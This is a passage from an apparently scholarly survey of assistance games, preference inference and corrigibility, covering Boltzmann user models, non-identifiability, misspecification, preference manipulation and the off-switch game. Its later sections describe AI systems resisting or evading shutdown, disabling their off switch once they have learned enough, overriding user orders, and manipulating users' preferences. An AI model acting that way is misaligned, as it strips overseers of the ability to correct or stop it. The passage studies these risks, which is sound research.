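| How the simulated user chooses | Right meal, literal robot | Right meal, pragmatic robot and pedagogic user |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
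| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A pedagogic user who made frequent mistakes (β = 2.5) did about as well as a flawless one who ignored the robot's reasoning. However, the simulated users followed exactly the formula the robot assumed, and real users may not.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the user is teaching. In their example, a robot watches someone cross an area with grass and pavement and tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who just wants to get across is equally likely to take either, while a person who is teaching walks on the grass on purpose. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot assumes the person isn't teaching and lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one in three. A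 pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching and rules it out completely, which is a mistake if they weren't.

They proved that the four possible pairs always rank in this order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. Pedagogic user, pragmatic robot
2. Pedagogic user, literal robot
3. Literal user, literal robot
4. Literal user, pragmatic robot

A pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic user, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic user with a literal robot. By definition, a pedagogic user does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal user does. A literal robot is the best response to a literal user, so a literal user with a pragmatic robot does no better than the other three pairs. A robot that is unsure which kind of user it has therefore risks less by interpreting the user literally.

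The results with real people favoured literal reading even more. Milli and Dragan used routes that 60 people had steered through a grid, some of them knowing that a learner would study the route. Even with the people who were teaching, the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. About 30% of those people behaved more like someone just doing the task. In a simulation of that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified. This is evidence against relying on one precise theory of how people teach by demonstration. It is less relevant to ordinary language, where people already share conventions such as taking "some" to mean "not all".

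### Corrections, silence and instructions as choices

Users also interrupt, complain, make corrections and say nothing. Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula can handle all of these if the designer specifies the set of options the user was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a *grounding function*, ψ, which translates each option c into robot behaviour. A shove or a sentence has no reward of its own, so the formula uses the reward of ψ(c) in place of the reward of c.

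| What the user does | Options the user had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two results | Either result | That result |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off, or does nothing | Off, or nothing | Stopping here, or finishing the plan |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that suits the task | Any behaviour that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
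| Praises or criticises | Praise, or criticism | What the robot did, or what the user had expected instead |

The formula automatically interprets instructions pragmatically, because it compares the instruction the user gave with others they could have given. For example, a robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a user who wanted it to stand still would have told it to.

Silence counts as evidence in the same way. Suppose the assistant starts to rewrite the letter while the user watches and can stop it. Stopping it is worth 0 points to the user, and letting it finish is worth 10 points if they wanted a rewrite and −10 if they didn't. With β = 0.2 on this scale, a user who wants the rewrite stays silent with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't with probability 0.12. If the user says nothing, the probability that they want a rewrite rises from 0.4 to 0.83.

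That inference depends on whether the user could have objected. If there is an even chance that they had left the room, silence raises the probability only to 0.53. More generally, Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the designer may get them wrong, which makes the inference less accurate. The risk is greater in conversation than with a robot arm, because nobody can list everything a person might have typed.

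A shared formula also makes evidence easy to combine. If the signals are independent once θ is known, the assistant multiplies their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. The user's choice of signal can also be informative. Hitting the off switch instead of offering a gentle correction suggests that the plan was more than slightly wrong. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

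The assistant can also work out which kind of feedback to ask for. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on β, and that for very error-prone users comparisons were more informative from the start. Someone giving a demonstration chooses from a huge number of possible paths, and an error-prone person will often choose one that reveals little. A comparison offers only two options, which the assistant can select so that either answer is useful.

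### What language adds

Language can express preferences about things that are not there, such as a poisonous mushroom that the learner has never seen. It is also harder to interpret than a pick between two answers. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people teach in whatever words they liked. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. A second player, who could see the values, sent messages after each of ten rounds. The messages fell into three types:

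- Evaluations, such as "Good job", refer to what the learner has just done.
- Imperatives, such as "You should have gone to the living room", refer to something it could have done.
- Descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", refer directly to a feature of the world.

The program measures how positive or negative a message is and identifies which features the message refers to. It then updates its estimate of each feature's value using Bayesian linear regression, which finds the values that best explain the messages' tone. "Good job" therefore raises the estimated value of whatever the learner collected in that round.

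A pragmatic version of the program adds two rules. It treats a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it assumes that features the teacher leaves out matter less. With new human teachers, this version earned 42.8% of the maximum score on average, against 34.7% for the literal version and 35.0% for a neural network trained on the earlier games. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score, earned 44.3%. Pragmatic reading clearly helped here, unlike in the grid experiment. The rules are crude but do not depend on a detailed model of how a teacher plans.

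A request can reveal lasting preferences as well as an immediate wish. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, imagine a user who asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The choice alone would suggest that the user may like JetBlue, expensive flights, or both. The wording suggests that the user chose the flight for its airline and may still prefer to pay less.

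Their user model is a weighted average of two reasons for saying something:

P(u | θ) = α·P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α)·P_reward(u | θ)

P_action is the probability of the message u if the user only wants to get the right flight today, and P_reward is its probability if the user is describing their general preferences. The experiments set α to 0.5. Lin and colleagues collected messages from pairs of people playing a booking game, then measured how often each model's estimate of θ correctly predicted the user's best flight among three new ones. The combined model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the description part alone, 52.8% for the action part alone, and 33% for guessing. The test used the games in which the players had communicated best, so typical messages may be harder to interpret.

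The wording helped most in the early rounds. Later messages added less because people kept mentioning the same few important features, but each new choice of flight still gave information about the other features. The model had no good way to determine whether someone who asked for "the cheap jetblue flight" liked JetBlue or was just identifying a flight.

In a 2022 experiment by Sumers and colleagues, 99 people advised tourists who were picking mushrooms. The advisers could give an instruction, which named a mushroom to take, or a description, which stated the value of a feature such as spots. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to unknown patches. A listener can therefore treat an instruction as a sign that the speaker is thinking only of the present case. A program that inferred both the speaker's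 time frame and their preferences earned an average reward of 0.94 in new patches, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. It also did better than programs that assumed a fixed time frame.

Language models can interpret all of these phrasings, but that doesn't guarantee that they update their beliefs correctly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained small models on a similar flight task, in which the assistant sees the user's choice after each of five rounds. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, compared versions of one of them, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with an ideal Bayesian assistant. Without extra training, the model agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations about as often as chance. Training on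 the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including those that turned out to be wrong, raised it to 84%. Unlike the true choices, which show only what the user wanted, those recommendations show what it was reasonable to conclude from the evidence so far.

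## When behaviour does not reveal preferences

If the designer's user model might be wrong, the assistant cannot fix it just by learning both the model and θ from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this requires further assumptions, however much the assistant observes and however much computing power it has.

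### Three users who act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To rule out a shortage of data as the problem, they assume the assistant already knows π and so can predict what the person would do in every situation.

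Suppose an assistant always offers a user a brief answer and a thorough one, and the user always picks the brief one. Three very different people could be making those choices:

| User | What they want | How they choose | What would serve them best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Brief answers | Picks the answer they value most | A brief answer |
| Anti-rational | Thorough answers | Picks the answer they value least | A thorough answer |
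| Indifferent | Neither in particular | Picks the brief answer out of habit | Either |

Longer observation cannot distinguish a rational user who wants brief answers from an anti-rational user who wants thorough ones, because both will keep making the same choices. Asking them doesn't help either, because a reply is also behaviour, and the anti-rational user would also say "brief".

In general, any policy is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. The indifferent user has a planner of this kind, which is compatible with every possible set of preferences.

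The same problem appears in the Boltzmann formula if β can be negative. The formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so a user with β = 2 who wants brevity and a user with β = −2 who wants thoroughness both pick the brief answer with probability 0.88. Suppose the assistant starts out 99% sure that β is 2 rather than −2, and considers the two intents equally likely. After a long run of mostly brief picks, it will be 99% sure that the user wants brevity. More picks won't make it any surer, because the 99% comes from the designer's assumption about β, which the user's choices can't change.

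Some ambiguity remains even when the user model is right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much remains for each of the common models. Part of it is harmless. For example, if a user always takes the best action, doubling every reward changes neither their behaviour nor which action is best. Other ambiguities disappear once the assistant has seen the person in enough different environments, but that does not help with the anti-rational user, who chooses badly in all of them.

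The assistant can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible, and the person's behaviour alone can never rule that reward function out.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Nobody would take the anti-rational user seriously. The explanation seems contrived, and the usual way to deal with contrived explanations is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler theories deserve more belief when several fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the razor does not help here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

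1. Applying p to R gives π, so a program for any compatible pair is almost a program for π already. No pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A line or two of code turns a program for π into a compatible pair. One such pair combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives 1 point for doing whatever π does, and its planner takes the highest immediate reward.
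3. These pairs are therefore among the simplest of all, although they reveal nothing about what the person wants.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function of any compatible pair gives another one of about the same length. The true pair therefore has a twin in which the person wants the exact opposite.

The true pair is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to record how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment that the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's rationality would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is longer, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable account. Step 4 does not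 depend on this conjecture, because even if the true pair were very short, its opposite would be about as short.

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair takes a single character, but only if they already knew the true pair.

### Where the missing assumption can come from

People routinely infer what others want, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which desires are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An assistant also needs normative assumptions to infer what people want.

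The Boltzmann formula with a positive β is one such assumption. It rules out the anti-rational user, but it treats all mistakes as random when many are systematic. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming *resource rationality* instead, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An assistant would then give more weight to a choice made after long thought than to a hurried one. Tan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that makes simplicity insufficient. Armstrong and Mindermann were sceptical of a related idea, that biases were rational in the environment where people evolved. They thought it extremely hard to apply, and pointed out that people's goals differ from what evolution selected for. The second objection is weaker against a version that refers only to limited time and attention.

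Combining several kinds of feedback does not resolve the ambiguity by itself, because π already covers everything a person might say or do. Jeon and colleagues give each kind of feedback its own β, and if every β changes sign along with the reward function, the model fits the combined evidence exactly as well as before. Extra feedback becomes useful once the designer trusts at least one kind, for example by assuming that people usually mean what they say when they have time to think. The assistant can then use the trusted kind to learn how people err in the others.

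Evidence about a decision-maker's internal reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. Both lines of reasoning lead her to call. Nobody can yet read a human brain well enough to tell them apart, but if Alice were a program, reading her code could settle the question, provided that a variable named something like "probability of winning" really stood for that.

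Language models offer a more practical source of assumptions. They learn from text in which people often explain, excuse and criticise one another's behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest building what language models learn about ideas such as helpfulness into more structured models of human decisions. This approach still assumes that the judgements in the text are broadly right, so it doesn't refute the theorem. Those judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

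A model trained on human judgements can also learn to favour features that people do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which can serve as the reward model in RLHF. Features such as flattery, padding and vagueness correlated positively with the models' choices (r = +0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (r = −0.12).

Ordinary biases can be as hard to detect as anti-rationality. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the options are study tips, and one works 40% of the time. A user who mistakes half of all failures for successes will think it works 70% of the time. If the same distortion applies to every tip, this user's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose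 tips really do work as often as the biased user thinks, so the observer can never do better than guess which user it has.

For some biases, intervening can distinguish biased users from unbiased ones. If the observer secretly makes the user's favourite tip fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it. A user with strong confirmation bias, who was already confident in the tip, explains away the failures and keeps using it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures is enough to tell these two users apart with any desired reliability. The test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the user already believes. It also requires an assistant to sabotage its user, which few users would welcome.

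### When the user model is slightly wrong

If the designer's user model is nearly right, the inferred preferences may or may not be nearly right too, depending on which preferences the designer allows for.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved an encouraging result. Let π* be the user's true policy and π̃ the assumed one, with θ* the true reward parameters and θ̃ those that the assistant infers. Then, on average over possible sets of data,

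E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·E[KL(π*‖π̃)]

The left side is the squared error in the inferred parameters. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts the user's choices, and is zero when the predictions are perfect. The guarantee assumes *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere as θ varies, at a rate of at least c. Roughly, this means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla cannot switch back to vanilla as their liking for chocolate grows.

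For example, let θ be how much more a brief answer is worth than a thorough one, on a scale from −1 to 1. With β = 2, the Boltzmann model meets the condition with c of about 0.42. If a model predicts that people pick the brief answer 83% of the time when the true rate is 88%, the divergence is about 0.01. If the true policy curves at least as strongly, the average squared error is at most 0.048, or an error of about 0.2 on the scale. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

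The condition can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They prove that, without the condition, an arbitrarily small error in the user model can produce a very large error in θ. In their proof, a user greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions, and all the actions in the data fall within that range. The model is accurate almost everywhere else, so its overall error is tiny.

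They consider this case contrived, and their experiments offer some support for that view. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed short of the pad because they misjudged gravity. The researchers then moved the assumed user model step by step from near-perfect play towards the way these people played. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sudden failures. This evidence is limited, however, because θ was a single number, the pad's horizontal position.

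Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They allow any reward function, and count two reward functions as close if they rank policies in nearly the same order. Under this measure, small errors in predicted behaviour are harmless only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour. The Boltzmann model cannot guarantee this, and neither can any other user model in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards. For example, with β = 2, a user who values brevity 0.01 more than thoroughness picks the brief answer 50.5% of the time, and a user who values thoroughness 0.01 more picks it 49.5% of the time, so opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. Mistaking one of these users for the other would do little harm, since neither cares much,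 and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure of closeness is strict.

Skalse and Abate's result about the discount factor is harder to dismiss. A reward function might give the user 9,000 points for opening a draft and take away 10,000 when they close it one step later. If the user's discount factor is 0.9, the later loss is worth 9,000 at the moment of opening, so the two cancel out and the user behaves as if neither existed. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the loss at 9,100, so it would count opening a draft as a net loss of 100 points, which outweighs the 10 points for a good letter. Because the user behaves identically with or without these extra rewards, the assistant must reach the same conclusion in both cases, and it will be badly wrong in at least one of them. Large enough rewards have this effect however small the error in the discount factor.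 Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how actions change the world. A wrong β doesn't affect the ranking of policies once the assistant has enough data, because it only rescales the rewards.

Hong and colleagues also studied errors in the discount factor and found that these had a bounded effect on behaviour. The two papers disagree because Hong and colleagues assume that a single θ fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate allow rewards like the 9,000 and 10,000 points. Restricting Θ to a few plausible intents that lead to different behaviour excludes such cases, but it brings back the risk that the true intent is not among them.

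The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and found that some biases made preferences easier to infer, as long as the robot had a correct model of the person's bias. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and chose a small nearby reward because a larger one was beyond that range. The robot inferred that the small reward must be nearly as good. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to reduce such errors: adding known biases to the user model by hand, or learning the model from data. Neither removes them completely, and a simulated user built on a faulty model will reproduce its faults.

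### When the assistant changes what the user wants

All these results treat θ as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world. The probability of the next state and the next θ is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), where θ now includes anything that affects how a person judges outcomes, such as beliefs and moods.

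In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this, and gives the first one −100 points. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as they come in, converting him pays off from the third step onwards. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, and the converted Bob would want it always to do so. No policy is best for both, so someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

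| Which preferences judge the outcome | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | It can pay to make the user easier to please |
| Those the user ends up with | Any influence is fine if the user approves afterwards |
| Those the user starts with | The assistant holds the user to old views |
| Those the user would have had without the assistant | The assistant cannot help the user improve on them, and may still have unwanted influence |
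| Those at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Often the assistant can do nothing |
| Those at this moment, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the assistant cannot plan |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it may still change the user |
| Every set the user could have, none of which may be worse served than without the assistant | Often the assistant can do nothing |

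A system that uses Bob's starting preferences can still manipulate him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back if he begins to change his mind. The last rule in the table is the most cautious, and under it the system does nothing in Bob's case.

Better inference would not solve this, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows every θ Bob could have and how each of its actions would change θ. The remaining problem is a moral choice. They are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

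In practice, the assistant would also have to recognise that a change had happened. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the assistant cannot determine this from behaviour either. When a manipulated person acts differently, they may now want something else, or they may want what they always did but the manipulation has overridden their ability to pursue it.

An assistant can influence what people want without manipulating them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people both reveal and form preferences through interaction. The user who wants a letter cleaned up may have no opinion about its tone until the assistant shows them two versions. Asking about tone then helps to create the preference, and the order of the versions might affect what the user decides. An assistance game describes this badly because it assumes that θ existed before the question.

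Tan and colleagues discuss a partial solution, which is to aim for what the user would want if they were better informed. This suits the letter example, because seeing the drafts teaches the user about their own taste. It is less useful when a person changes without becoming better informed, for example by taking up a new way of life or adapting to an addictive product.

### Whether preferences are the right target

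Tan and colleagues go further and argue that an assistant should not treat a person's preferences as its ultimate target. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another, which people construct from their reasons and values. A system that learns the ranking without the reasons will struggle to predict what they would endorse in a new situation. For example, someone who prefers the polite version of a letter to their landlord may value courtesy, or may just be afraid of eviction. Their reason affects whether they would also choose the polite version when writing to someone who has no power over them.

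A reward function also assumes that every pair of options can be compared. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equal. An assistant that assigns each option a number and recommends the higher one attributes to the person a preference they do not have.

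Tan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant would admit that some choices are hard and help the user make an informed decision without steering it. It would let the user's values develop and refuse to help harm others. They argue that chatbot developers already do something like this, since they usually ask annotators whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

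The best defence of preferences starts with the role this proposal still gives them. Tan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can work well for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will trade one value against another. Their good assistant also has to learn what each user prefers, and the first quality they require of it is that it not presume to be certain, for which they cite the 2016 paper on assistance games. Agreed standards would also have to be inferred from behaviour, because developers would learn them from people's judgements, and annotators can be biased or disagree. A user can at least correct an assistant that has misread their preferences, but has less say over a standard that other people have set.

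For the letter to the landlord, both approaches produce much the same assistant, which finds out whether the user wants proofreading or a rewrite. They differ over the user who is deciding whether to emigrate. An assistant built to satisfy preferences would keep asking questions until it could rank the two countries, while Tan and colleagues would have it recognise that the user may have no ranking of them.

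## When uncertainty makes an assistant accept correction

An assistant that has misread its user does less harm if the user can stop it. But almost any objective gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the user's preferences can give an assistant a reason to be corrigible without any special rule about shutdown.

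### The off-switch game

The assistant is considering one action, which is worth U to the user. The user knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the user, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The user then lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

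Suppose the user always decides correctly, and so allows the action only when U is not negative. Waiting then yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Averaged over the assistant's belief, acting is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be lower than either alternative, so waiting is never worse. The incentive to wait is its advantage over the better alternative:

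Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Without waiting for the user's decision, the assistant would act if E[U] is positive and switch off if E[U] is negative. Waiting improves on acting by avoiding the cases where U is negative, and on switching off by keeping the cases where U is positive. Waiting is therefore strictly better whenever the assistant gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, because the user's decision reveals whether U is positive before the assistant acts.

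*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's 2019 book. An assistant must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her, U, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from avoiding a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

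The calculation assumes that asking causes no inconvenience. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lists this as one of three assumptions behind the result, along with a rational user and a one-round game. If answering inconvenienced Alice by more than 8 points, the assistant should book without asking.

### How much user error the incentive can withstand

Now suppose Alice decides wrongly with probability ε, whatever U is. When she is wrong, she turns down hotels she would have liked and accepts the ones she wouldn't, so the value of waiting becomes

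(1 − ε) × 18 + ε × 0.4 × (−20) = 18 − 26ε

This falls to 10 when ε is 8/26, or about 0.31. If Alice is wrong more often than that, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

The assistant tolerates less error as its belief narrows. In each row below, booking at once is still worth 10 on average:

| Range of U | Value of waiting, no errors | Incentive Δ | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
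|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10% |
| −2 to 22 | 10.08 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the assistant is sure that Alice will not dislike the hotel. Asking her gains nothing even if she never makes mistakes, and any chance of a mistake makes asking worse than not asking. An assistant with a fixed objective is always in this position. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, in several models of imperfect users, the assistant leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

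A constant error rate is harsh, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose Alice gets every choice wrong when the stakes are below 5 points either way, and every other choice right. She is still wrong 10% of the time, but her mistakes cost only 0.25 points on average, compared with 2.6 if they fall at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, which has this property to a milder degree. For a belief that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

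Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the user lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. The second term is what the assistant would lose if the switch operated at random, independently of U. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty multiplied by a measure of how closely the user's decisions follow U. If the decisions were unrelated to U, this term would be zero, and waiting would not be worthwhile however uncertain the assistant was. So, in the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

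The assistant must therefore treat the user's decisions as evidence about what the user wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this an engineering commitment in its own right, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that one cannot infer both a person's preferences and their rationality from behaviour without further assumptions.

Designers could strengthen the assistant's incentive to accept correction by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but it would then choose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this loss grows with the number of actions the assistant can choose from. They conclude that an overconfident assistant will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

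### The cost of obedience

An assistant that always gives way to users will repeat their mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the example of a self-driving car. It should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" models a user who gives an order at each step and an assistant that learns about the user's preferences, θ, from the orders and decides whether to follow them. The paper proves that an assistant that acts on the mean of its belief about θ earns at least as much on average as one that follows every order. The two behave identically only if the user never gives a wrong order. As the first assistant learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right. Its advantage over the obedient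 assistant is eventually largest with very error-prone users, although it learns from them more slowly.

On this account, an assistant should largely stop deferring as it learns what users want. The main reason for caution, given in the same paper, is that the theorem assumes the assistant has the right model of what users care about. If the model leaves out a feature that matters to the user, the assistant disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features, the assistant obeys more and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the assistant too many features rather than too few.

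They also suggest estimating θ more simply, by choosing the value that makes the user's orders most likely and ignoring the prior. An assistant that does this follows the user's first order whenever some value of θ would make that order the best one. If it is about to disobey a first order, that is a sign its model is missing something, and it can default to obeying.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

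People need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty fails to make an assistant accept shutdown in these cases, because a mistake in its reward function or prior can remove the incentive to do so.

In his example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action earns 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action always earns 1. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky reward as 2 + 52θ. This faulty system is uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the user says can change its choice, even an order to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the user loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other case earns more than 2, so the user's expected reward is negative.

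The result improves if the designers hard-code the system to shut down on command. The user can then order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, which earns 0.9 points on average. However, the faulty system will avoid the situation where the button works if it can, and the expected loss then returns. Rewarding the system for shutting down does not solve the problem either. If the reward is large, even a working system shuts itself down and achieves nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the system would have earned by continuing, the system will get around the button for even the smallest benefit.

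Carey accepts that the original theorems hold when the prior and the reward function are free of errors. A broader range of θ would not have helped here, because the error was in how the system converted θ into reward. This case therefore falls outside the defence that the prior only has to be broad, which the finding by Milli and colleagues about extra features supports. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small component that designers can verify. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes a related approach. It gives the assistant separate goals of deferring to people and keeping the switch usable, and ranks both above its task. This gives up the original hope that uncertainty alone would produce deference.

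### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty might also protect only temporarily. *Fully updated deference* sets out this objection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised it in reply to Russell's research group.

In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn about U only from the user's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. Suppose the assistant could instead disable its switch, read Alice's old travel reviews and work out U exactly. This would earn 18 points on average, the same as asking an Alice who never makes mistakes. If she is wrong one time in ten, asking earns only 15.4, so the assistant does better by disabling the switch. Once it has learned all it can, it has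 no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes learning.

This does no harm if the assistant ends up with the right answer, since it will then book exactly the hotels Alice would like. It is dangerous if the assistant's prior leads it to a wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, unsure only which colour that is. Observing people would help it choose the colour but would never lead it to question whether it should make paperclips.

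*Fully updated deference* considers several repairs, and each fails for a different reason:

- Designers could make the assistant believe that it cannot learn what people want by watching them. But then it would learn nothing from seeing someone reach for the switch, and would have no reason to give way.
- They could give it uncertainty that no evidence can resolve. It would then maximise the average of the remaining possibilities, which is a fixed objective again. Some uncertainty of this kind can remain even with a perfect user, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves for cases where the same action is best under two different goals.
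- They could plan to correct the prior later. The assistant would have the same reason to resist this as a conventional system has to resist a change to its objective.

The article accepts that the problem would disappear if the assistant had a prior good enough that updating on the available evidence reliably led to people's true values. Designers could then let it learn at any speed. Such a prior might also be much simpler to write down than the values themselves, although the article says that nobody had produced a workable proposal by 2017. The dispute is therefore largely about whether designers can write this prior, which Carey also doubts. The objection is weaker for an assistant that learns about its users mainly from what they tell it, because it cannot finish learning without them, and stronger for one that can study people independently and interfere with its own switch.

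### Listening is not the same as obeying

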